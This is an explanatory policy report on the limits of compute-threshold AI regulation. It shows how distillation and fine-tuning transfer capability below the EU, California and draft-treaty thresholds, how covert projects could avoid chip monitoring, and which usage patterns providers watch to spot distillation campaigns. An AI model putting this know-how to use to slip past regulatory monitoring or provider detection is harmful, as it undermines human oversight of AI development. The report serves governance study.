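# Derivative models and covert projects outside compute monitoring

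## What compute monitoring measures and what it leaves out

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power that developers use to build it. An AI model learns by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, through a long series of calculations on specialised chips. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one such calculation, roughly a single multiplication or addition. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train a model. Laws in the European Union and California, and several proposals for international agreements, set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer.

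A compute rule's monitored perimeter consists of the models, developers, data centres and chips that the rule measures. Capability can also build up outside that perimeter. A developer can train a model to imitate the answers of someone else's model, or continue training that model's weights. Others can train new models in runs too small to reach the rule's threshold, or in secret on hardware that no authority knows about. How well regulators could detect any of this depends first on what the rule counts.

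### Why regulators count computation

Regulators care about what a model can do, but nobody can measure that before the model exists. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that they would prefer to limit training by the resulting model's capabilities. They limit computation instead because it is the available proxy.

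Training compute is a fairly good proxy for a model's capabilities. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, collects the reasons. As developers add compute, data and parameters (weights), a model's prediction errors fall smoothly. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored near zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Still, no developer can train without compute, a developer can estimate the total from the plan for the run, and an auditor can check it afterwards. Large totals cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small firms.

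Compute also has a physical side that the other ingredients of AI lack. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) considered whether inspectors could account for electricity or algorithms instead. Electricity has too many other uses, and stored algorithms and data take up too little space, but thousands of high-end AI chips are much easier to count.

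For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, a standard approximation gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that the model reads in training. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

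6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Training compute is a total number of operations (FLOP), while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, the data-centre chip commonly used for comparison, is rated at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Assuming training reaches 40% of that speed, 2,000 H100s would finish training the 70-billion-parameter model in about three months.

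Training compute has become a less reliable guide to capability since legislators first adopted it. Epoch AI, a research institute, wrote with contributors from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter that pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Later stages now matter more and can add more capability per FLOP. OpenAI's o1-high scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o, and Epoch AI guessed that the extra reasoning training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built from GPT-4o, so the comparison is rough. Part of the gain also came from letting the model work longer on each question after training, and existing training thresholds do not cover that computation, according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

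Better algorithms add to the drift by steadily reducing the compute needed for a given capability. *The role of compute thresholds* therefore recommends using a threshold as a filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and having regulators update it over time. That seems right, but the filter is useful only if most models below the threshold are harmless.

### Three thresholds

The 70-billion-parameter model comes out very differently under the EU's law, California's law and the draft treaty.

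| Threshold | Instrument | Status | Consequence above the line | The 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Proposal | Ban on the training run | 6.3 times the limit |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Law, in force | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties | 63% of the line |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | Reports on models and incidents; safety frameworks from the largest developers | 6.3% of the line |

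The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained on more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. Its provider must then assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents. The provider may contest the classification with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, so the 70-billion-parameter model could still face these duties. The amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026 did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

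Before California set its figure, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required reports on models above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on entering office. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model above the state's threshold or starts a run intended to cross it. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release the model, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send the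 state regular summaries of their assessments of risks from using their own models internally.

Scher and colleagues' treaty would be far stricter, though they say the political will for it does not yet exist. Besides the ban at 10^24 FLOP, the treaty would require developers to report any run above 10^22 FLOP in advance, disclose its code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. It would also ban further training above 10^23 FLOP for models that predate the treaty.

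The treaty also covers hardware. Any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100 chip, whichever chips provide it) would have to be in a declared data centre, meaning one its government has reported to the treaty body. Governments would register every such cluster and update the register at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would approach this threshold.

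The chip limit is meant to make the FLOP limits enforceable. At full rated speed, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, two years to reach 10^24, and more than twelve years to train the 70-billion-parameter model. Real runs are slower. An owner who stays below the registration line could still start a prohibited run, but it would take a very long time to finish.

Other designs are looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight treaty and verification proposals, only four of which give figures. The thresholds for their outright bans range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. This thousandfold spread reflects disagreement about where danger begins, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. They deliberately set their threshold low, partly to allow for better algorithms.

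### Four places to draw the perimeter

The EU applies its rule to individual models. This keeps the rule close to what might do harm, and it works whatever company or country a model comes from. But the regulator depends on others, usually the developer, to learn each model's training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the regimes it examined in three jurisdictions all rely on self-reported figures. None had an independent technical means of checking those figures or whether developers had disclosed every relevant run. A model can also be more capable than its own training compute suggests if it learned from a stronger one.

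A model's compute triggers SB 53, but the duties fall on its developer. Epoch AI mentions regulation of whole organisations as one way round disputes over which computation counts, since a company's duties need not depend on the exact total for each model. The reach of such rules then depends on which companies qualify. Because SB 53 uses a revenue test, a start-up with billions from investors but few sales could train a model above 10^26 operations without having to publish a safety framework. According to the statute's own findings, models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

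Monitoring declared data centres shows inspectors where the machines are, but not what they are doing. Baker and colleagues stress that there is a large gap between locating a data centre and determining its use. This monitoring also does not cover undeclared sites.

Chips are the finest-grained unit to monitor, since an authority can in principle track each one from the factory. The main difficulty is the chips already in circulation. Some proposals would track only new production, assuming that new chips will soon outnumber old ones. Scher and colleagues reject this because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Any workable chip rule would also leave out small holdings, and a register of chips does not record which weights are running on them.

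Regulators can combine these perimeters, as the draft treaty does. This closes some gaps, but a small computer running a model derived from a large one can still fall outside all four.

### Declared and undeclared compute

Baker and colleagues divide the work of verifying a government's report on its compute clusters into two tasks: checking the declared uses of compute and establishing that there are no undeclared uses.

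To check a declared use, an inspector confirms that the reported training run produced the reported model, and then that the model complies with the rules. The inspector can work from the weights, data, code and stated amount of computation. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model reports training on 15 trillion tokens, the inspector can use the formula to calculate the total computation and compare it with the chip records.

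Ruling out undeclared uses is harder, because the inspector has to show that none exist. Part of a declared cluster could run unreported work, or an entire cluster could be missing from the declaration, hidden in a corner of a known data centre, at a separate site, or across many places. Baker and colleagues argue that a determined violator will exploit whichever check is least likely to catch the violation, so a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. Excellent audits of declared training runs add little if a rival can build a second cluster unnoticed. Small violations in several places could also add up to a large one, so the working paper suggests a lower limit for each check as a buffer.

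All of this applies to large-scale compute, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. The 70-billion-parameter model, at 2,000 H100s for three months, is near the bottom of that range. Baker and colleagues deliberately left out smaller uses because checking them would require more precise methods and more intrusion into lower-performance clusters and even consumer hardware. This choice is defensible and limits government overreach, but it also leaves out most of the computation involved in adapting an existing model.

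### Inherited compute and new compute

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold stay non-dangerous. There are two kinds of routes around monitoring, and each mainly threatens one of these conditions.

A derivative model gets part of its capability from another model. Its developer may train a new model (the student) on the outputs of an existing one (the teacher), which is called distillation, or continue training existing weights on new data, which is called fine-tuning. Either way, the derivative benefits from computation that someone has already done, often openly and under monitoring. This casts doubt on the assumption that a model trained with little compute is harmless. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on another 10 billion tokens would take 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP, which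 is less than a thousandth of the original run and below even the treaty's reporting threshold.

Regulators lack a way to link a derivative model to its parent. They need a rule for how much of the parent's compute to count in the derivative's total, and evidence of descent when a developer denies it. The useful evidence is in provider records, the models' outputs and the weights. Searching for hidden data centres would not help much with this, since there may be no large cluster to find.

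Independent training uses new compute outside compute monitoring. Some of it is lawful. Under the EU Act, a developer who trains from scratch on 8 × 10^24 FLOP stays below the presumption threshold and has no need to hide. A covert project, by contrast, conceals AI development from a body entitled to know about it. If it trains a powerful model from scratch, comparing that model with others reveals nothing, because it has no parent model. But the project still has to obtain, house and power its chips, and recruit people who know how to use them. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. Detection therefore means finding the hardware and the people, and it tests the assumption that advanced training needs monitored clusters.

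A covert project can also start from an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. It then needs hardware only for the additional training, so inspectors would be looking for a much smaller operation. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these models would have open weights, and Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using them, so they propose a separate ban on further training above 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen H100s at full rated speed would reach that limit in about ten weeks.

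## How distillation carries capability into a new model

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs. Companies routinely use it to turn their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and many open-weight models have licences that let anyone distil them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, classes both uses as authorised distillation in its issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Other developers train on a closed model's outputs without its owner's permission. A student can improve sharply after half an hour of training.

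### From prompts to a trained student

A developer chooses prompts, collects the teacher's answers, filters them, and trains the student on what remains. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) documents each of these steps for a very small distillation.

They gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly mathematics, with some science, law and logic. They sent the questions to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and saved its answers and reasoning traces, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. They then threw out failed requests and badly formatted examples. They planned to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so they also removed every question that it or a smaller model from the same family could already solve. From the remaining 24,496 questions they drew 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those with long traces.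 Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would leave unregistered.

Selection mattered more than volume. Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain over training on the chosen 1,000. Models trained on 1,000 examples that the researchers picked at random, or only for length or variety, did about 30% worse on average on a mathematics test. Correctness seems to have mattered less. An automated grader judged only 53.6% of the teacher's answers in the final set to be right, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted to capture the reasoning process.

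### Matching text and matching probabilities

The simplest training objective is the one that developers already use in pre-training, which is to predict the next token. For each token t in the teacher's text:

loss = −log p_S(t)

Here p_S(t) is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. If training raises that probability from 20% to 80%, the loss falls from 1.6 to 0.2. This objective requires only text from the teacher.

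The older objective uses more information. Before a model produces a token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The finished text reveals only which token came out. The probabilities also reveal which alternatives were close and which were absurd, and a student can learn from that. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, the 2015 paper that set out this approach, softens the probabilities with a temperature τ. If z_i is the score of token i, then:

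p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

loss = −τ² × Σ_i p_T,i × log p_S,i

The subscripts T and S stand for teacher and student. Minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

Suppose that three candidate tokens have teacher scores of 4, 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%. At a temperature of 2, they become about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the student gets a stronger signal about the two less likely tokens. A higher temperature also shrinks each training adjustment by a factor of roughly τ², and the multiplier in front of the sum offsets this. Developers can combine the two objectives in a weighted average.

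Anyone who can get answers from the teacher can use the first objective, but using the second in full requires the teacher's weights or a service that exposes its probabilities. *Explaining Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation as Data-Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes an early version of the first objective, which Kim and Rush introduced for translation in 2016. A large model translates a set of sentences, and a smaller model trains on the resulting pairs. This improved English–German translation by up to 4 points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. Some researchers reserve the word distillation for matching probabilities, but the text-only method matters more for closed models, whose owners don't release the weights.

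### A cheap step on an expensive base

Take a student with 32 billion parameters and one billion tokens of teacher text. The usual formula gives the cost of one pass through the text:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^9) = 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP

A teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, would have used about 500,000 times as much compute as the student's run. The student's run would also be about one-fiftieth of the 10^22 FLOP above which the draft treaty requires runs to be reported. The s1 run was even smaller, at most about 2.5 × 10^19 operations. That is the total for sixteen H100s working at full rated speed for 26 minutes, and real training is slower.

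These figures leave out the model that the developer started from. According to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba's pre-training data for that family of models came to 18 trillion tokens. If the 32-billion-parameter version read all of them, its pre-training cost was:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) = 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 18,000 times the compute used in the distillation step. It is also more than three times the level at which the draft treaty would ban a training run, though well below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

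The best-known example is R1, an open-weight reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 together with six smaller students. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The base model of the 32-billion-parameter student had taken nearly as much compute to train. Epoch AI also estimates that R1 produced about 4 billion tokens of training data for the students. One pass through that data would take the 32-billion-parameter student about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP. R1, which uses 37 billion of its parameters on each token, would have needed about 3 × 10^20 FLOP to generate the data. Each figure is less than 0.1% of the compute used to pre-train either model.

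Someone also has to pay for the teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked out when that expense is worthwhile. Their accounting, in simplified form, is:

total compute ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, for the student (S) and the teacher (T). The terms are the compute used to train the student, run the teacher on the student's data, and train the teacher. A developer who uses someone else's finished model as the teacher does not need the compute in the last term, which is usually the largest. Whether a regulator should still count that compute toward the student is a separate question.

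The team, mostly Apple employees, trained student and teacher models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They used the probability objective from the start of pre-training. They measured how well each student predicted new text and fitted a formula that matched the results to within about 1%.

Distillation never beat ordinary training of a single student when the compute used to train the teacher was counted. If a teacher already existed, distillation did better up to a certain amount of compute, which grew with the size of the student. Beyond that amount, ordinary training on enough data did as well or better. The models were small by current standards, and prediction error is only loosely related to what a model can do, so the exact crossover points may not apply to frontier systems.

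### How much of the teacher's skill the student gains

A student's final score can mislead, since a strong base would have scored well anyway. A fairer measure is the share of the gap between student and teacher that training closes:

share closed = (score after − score before) / (teacher's score − score before)

*Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls this distillation efficiency. It can be negative if the student gets worse, and it becomes unstable when teacher and student start close together.

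DeepSeek trained its students on 800,000 text examples, mostly of R1's reasoning, using only next-token prediction. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares this method with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training rewards its successes. The researchers trained two models from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base, one on R1's answers and the other by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. At that scale, learning from a stronger model's solutions worked far better than trial and error. The distilled model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American secondary-school students, compared with 47.0% for the reinforcement-learning model. It also led by 17 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

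The s1 student solved 15 of the 30 AIME problems after its 26 minutes of training, up from 8. When the researchers made it reason for longer on each problem, it solved 17, one fewer than its teacher. Each problem is worth over three percentage points, so the close scores are weak evidence that the student matched its teacher. There is stronger evidence that the student improved, because its score also rose from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

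The newest measurements cover long tasks, in which a model works as an agent and takes many actions in a row. *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model, as a teacher. OpenAI hides that model's full reasoning from customers and returns its actions with short summaries, so the student models learned only from those actions and summaries. The two tests were AppWorld, in which a model carries out errands in everyday apps, and SWE-bench Verified, in which it tries to fix 500 real software faults.

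| Student and teacher | Test | Before | After | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 1,000 examples | AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-32B from R1, 800,000 examples | AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-32B from R1, 800,000 examples | MATH-500 | 84.0 | 94.3 | 97.3 | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-32B from R1, 800,000 examples | GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 | 58% |
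| Qwen3-32B from GPT-5.6 Luna | AppWorld | 11.5 | 59.1 | 89.3 | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B from GPT-5.6 Luna | SWE-bench Verified | 5.8 | 35.2 | 88.2 | 36% |

The scores are percentages. The starting scores in the R1 rows are for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which may not be the exact version DeepSeek trained, so the shares in those rows are rough.

The students closed most of the gap in competition mathematics, somewhat more than half on science questions, and about a third in software repair. This makes sense if a reasoning style is easier to pass on than knowledge or the ability to stay on track through a long task. On AppWorld, the student picked up much of the teacher's skill but less of its reliability, so its result looks weaker when scored by scenario. The 168 tasks fall into 56 scenarios, and the student completed every task in only 33.9% of scenarios, against 82.1% for the teacher.

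The students trained on little teacher data. For AppWorld, Kopiczko and colleagues recorded 270 runs by the teacher on 90 training tasks, and for software repair they used 2,970 successful runs. Hiding the teacher's reasoning did not prevent the transfer. A student with 4 billion parameters that trained only on the teacher's actions, without the summaries, still went from 7% to 35% on AppWorld. But each student practised in the environment where it was later tested, so these results are limited evidence of whether the skill would carry over to a different kind of job.

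### Imitation and competence

Researchers used to be much more sceptical about text-only distillation. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that open models trained on a closed model's answers took on its style and followed instructions better, but made little progress in factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. Human raters had trouble seeing this gap in ability. The paper concluded that a company could protect its lead by building a powerful base model, since rivals could copy little more than its style.

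Less than two years later, the R1 student models showed real gains in coding and mathematics, so the earlier conclusion no longer holds in general. By then, open base models had become much stronger, and teacher models had begun producing long reasoning traces.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) gives some idea of how much the traces contribute. It compares a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on traces from three commercial models with a version trained only on questions and answers. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the traces raised accuracy from 3% to between 52% and 55%. Part of this gain probably came from learning to present an answer in the expected form, as the untrained model's score of below 1% suggests. On the harder MATH problems, which were well beyond the reach of such a small model, the traces raised accuracy only from 11% to between 12% and 16%.

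The old complaint that distilled models copy a teacher's style better than its substance also still holds in places. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) describes student models with under a billion parameters that learned to summarise documents. They closed 92% of the gap to the teacher on summary length, but only 12% on faithfulness to the source, which a casual reader would be slower to notice.

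The base model sets much of the limit on how capable a student can become. DeepSeek trained all six of its students on R1's output, yet their AIME scores ranged from 28.9% for the one with 1.5 billion parameters to 72.6% for the one with 32 billion. Their GPQA Diamond scores ranged from 33.8% to 65.2%, with the highest from the 70-billion-parameter Llama student. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested students of three sizes by giving them the beginning of a correct solution and asking them to finish it. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, succeeded 71% of the time, and the largest, with 4 billion, 92%.

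Such results raise the question of how much distillation transfers. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the s1 result as evidence that the ability to reason was already latent in the base model's weights and that 1,000 examples brought it out. Training worked even though almost half the traces were wrong, which fits this reading because wrong answers cannot have taught the student much mathematics. But latent ability probably does not explain everything. The R1 student started from a model of the same family and size and scored 23 points higher on AIME than s1 did without extra thinking time. It had 800 times as many examples and a stronger teacher, and either could account for part of the lead. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether training on 1,000 examples could ever match the R1 student.

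Whether the examples add a skill or uncover it, the developer has a much more capable model after a training run that no compute threshold would catch. But the explanation affects what a regulator should watch. If most of the skill is already in the base model, the release of a strong open-weight base matters more than access to any particular teacher.

### When a better teacher does not help

The strongest available model is not always the best teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher helped the student up to a point, after which the student got worse. They traced this to a gap between the teacher's and student's capacity to learn. A very capable teacher makes distinctions that a weak student is trained to match but cannot reproduce. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar effect with reasoning traces, where small models learn more from a weaker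 teacher's short explanations than from a frontier model's elaborate ones.

*Agent Memory Distillation* (2026) reports that stronger teachers reliably improved an 8-billion-parameter student's results on AppWorld, but not a 4-billion-parameter student's. The smaller student did best with GPT-5-mini, reaching 49%, although that teacher completed only half the tasks itself. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which completed 82%, it reached 38%. This is only a parallel case, because the method gives the student stored lessons from the teacher's successful runs and does not train it on the teacher's outputs.

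Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, also reports that teams working on open reasoning models have found it very hard to update their training data with the strongest available teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller and less obvious model. A company that restricts access only to its flagship may therefore leave a good teacher available for others to distill.

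Long tasks add another problem, because a student that only copies its teacher has never practised recovering from its own mistakes. When it makes a mistake, it ends up in a situation the teacher never reached and makes another. One remedy is on-policy distillation, in which the student makes its own attempts and the teacher scores them. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared the two approaches on long tasks and found that a student that imitated successful responses finished 4.4 points below one that learned from its own scored attempts. On-policy distillation requires access to the teacher throughout training, so it is harder to do with a batch of answers collected in advance.

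### Passing the teacher and moving the frontier

Student models sometimes outperform their teachers. Some of the student models trained by Busbridge and colleagues predicted text better than their teachers did. In *Agent Memory Distillation*, the 8-billion-parameter student beat two of its four teachers, scoring 52% against GPT-5-mini's 50% and 39% against Qwen3-32B's 34%. *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports a student that scored 4.7 points above its teacher, though the student handled only some of the agent's decisions and the rest of the system stayed the same.

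In none of these cases does a student outperform the best existing models. The same 8-billion-parameter student scored 59% with GPT-5.5 as its teacher, while GPT-5.5 itself scored 91%. A student can beat a mediocre teacher because it already has abilities from pre-training, but that advantage disappears when the teacher is the strongest model available.

Epoch AI concludes that training on a rival's outputs helps a developer catch up but does not by itself let it overtake the rival. It guesses, on evidence it calls patchy, that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar capability with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. The saving can be far larger for narrow skills. On the MATH benchmark, the R1 students matched models that would have needed orders of magnitude more pre-training. A regulator worried about one dangerous skill should probably give more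 weight to the saving for narrow skills than to the saving for broad capability.

The record of open-weight models is consistent with this view. Since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI. Their developers can use closed models as teachers, but this has not been enough to put open-weight models ahead. This is weak evidence, because chips, staff and release decisions also affect the lag.

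Inside a leading company, distillation can help advance the frontier as well as spread it. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes developers who train several specialist models by reinforcement learning and then distil them into a single model. The result can be better overall than any of its teachers, and if the specialists are at the frontier, the combined model is too. The new ability comes from the reinforcement learning rather than the distillation.

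An outsider could also distill a model first and then train it further. DeepSeek applied no reinforcement learning to its student models and said that adding it could improve them substantially. Lambert thinks this later training now accounts for a growing share of a model's final performance, so distillation contributes less. The later training also costs more than distillation. DeepSeek judged that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning, which are the parts of development that use enough chips that compute monitoring might detect them.

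## Detecting distillation through a provider's service

Training a student model can use far too little compute to fall under a compute rule, but the developer first has to collect the teacher model's answers. When the teacher is a closed model, those answers come through a service run by the teacher's owner, who can see the requests.

In February 2026 the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. If each exchange had 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens. One pass through them would take a 32-billion-parameter student:

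6 × (32 × 10^9) × (32 × 10^9) = 6.1 × 10^21 FLOP

This is below even the 10^22 FLOP reporting threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The provider's records may be the only way for anyone outside the student model's developer to notice the distillation while it is under way.

### What a provider can see

AI companies sell access to their models through chat subscriptions and through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's own software send requests. The provider collects contact and payment details when a customer opens an account, and it receives the text, time and network address of each request. It cannot tell from this information what the customer later does with the answers, so it has to infer distillation from patterns of use.

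In September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI jointly published the most detailed public list of such patterns in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory for American AI developers. The table combines the agencies' indicators with Anthropic's from *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Some of the agencies' indicators come from summaries of the advisory in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

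| Record | Possible sign of distillation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Account details | Many accounts with similar registration details | A university or company enrolling its members |
| Payments | One payment method behind many accounts; use out of proportion to the subscription | An employer paying for its staff |
| Network origin | Requests from known resellers; sudden changes in identifying data | Travel, or a privacy service |
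| Prompt content | Near-identical prompts about one skill; requests to write out reasoning or grade answers | Software that fills in a template; testing a product |
| Volume | A new subscription that reaches its limit at once; up to millions of queries on one topic | A product launch |
| Timing | Use around the clock with no idle periods; many accounts active in step | Scheduled software |

A student model needs many good answers about a few valuable skills, so many prompts about the same few skills can be a sign of distillation. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One such prompt is harmless, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

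Some requests can be a sign of distillation because they produce training material directly. Anthropic saw prompts that asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. Others asked Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria, and a developer can use those grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. According to Semafor, OpenAI told Congress in a February 2026 letter that it also uses machine learning and human reviewers to find users who score its models' responses, try to extract the models' reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data.

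Volume is less useful for detecting distillation when a provider looks at one account at a time. The 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's case came through about 24,000 accounts, or roughly 670 each. A busy programmer could plausibly send that many requests in a few weeks. The total looks unusual only once the provider connects the accounts, so shared payment methods and matching times are important evidence.

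Small distillations may not stand out. For s1, Muennighoff and colleagues sent Gemini about 59,000 questions and needed only 1,000 of the answers. A single ordinary business customer could send 59,000 requests. Provider monitoring is therefore better suited to detecting the large campaigns that a leading developer might run than a small group copying one narrow skill.

### The accusations and the replies

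Anthropic says it linked each of the three campaigns to a company with high confidence. It used network addresses, request metadata (the technical details attached to each request) and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills that it sought | Anthropic's evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive queries | Metadata that led to specific researchers |
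| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

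In its February letter to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, OpenAI warned that safeguards often disappear when developers copy capabilities through distillation, which could allow misuse in biology or chemistry (Taipei Times, 2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that both companies blamed developers in China, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

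The US government made the same charge in a White House memo in April. In July it accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3 and of using banned Nvidia chips, according to the OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026).

The joint advisory of 8 September goes much further. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that these companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. The agencies list versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the source models.

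More accusations followed within weeks. Anthropic's second report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of an article in The Hacker News, gives a figure of 151 million exchanges for Alibaba alone. That would be more than nine times the February total for all three companies, though a second-hand summary is weak evidence for so large a number. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026), Anthropic also claimed that Chinese developers had sent their customers' prompts to Claude and passed off the answers as their own, exposing sensitive military and government data.

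Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, and it linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

China's government rejects the accusations. Its embassy called the White House's April claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. After the September advisory, an embassy spokesman called the charges an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Moonshot had told Chinese media that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

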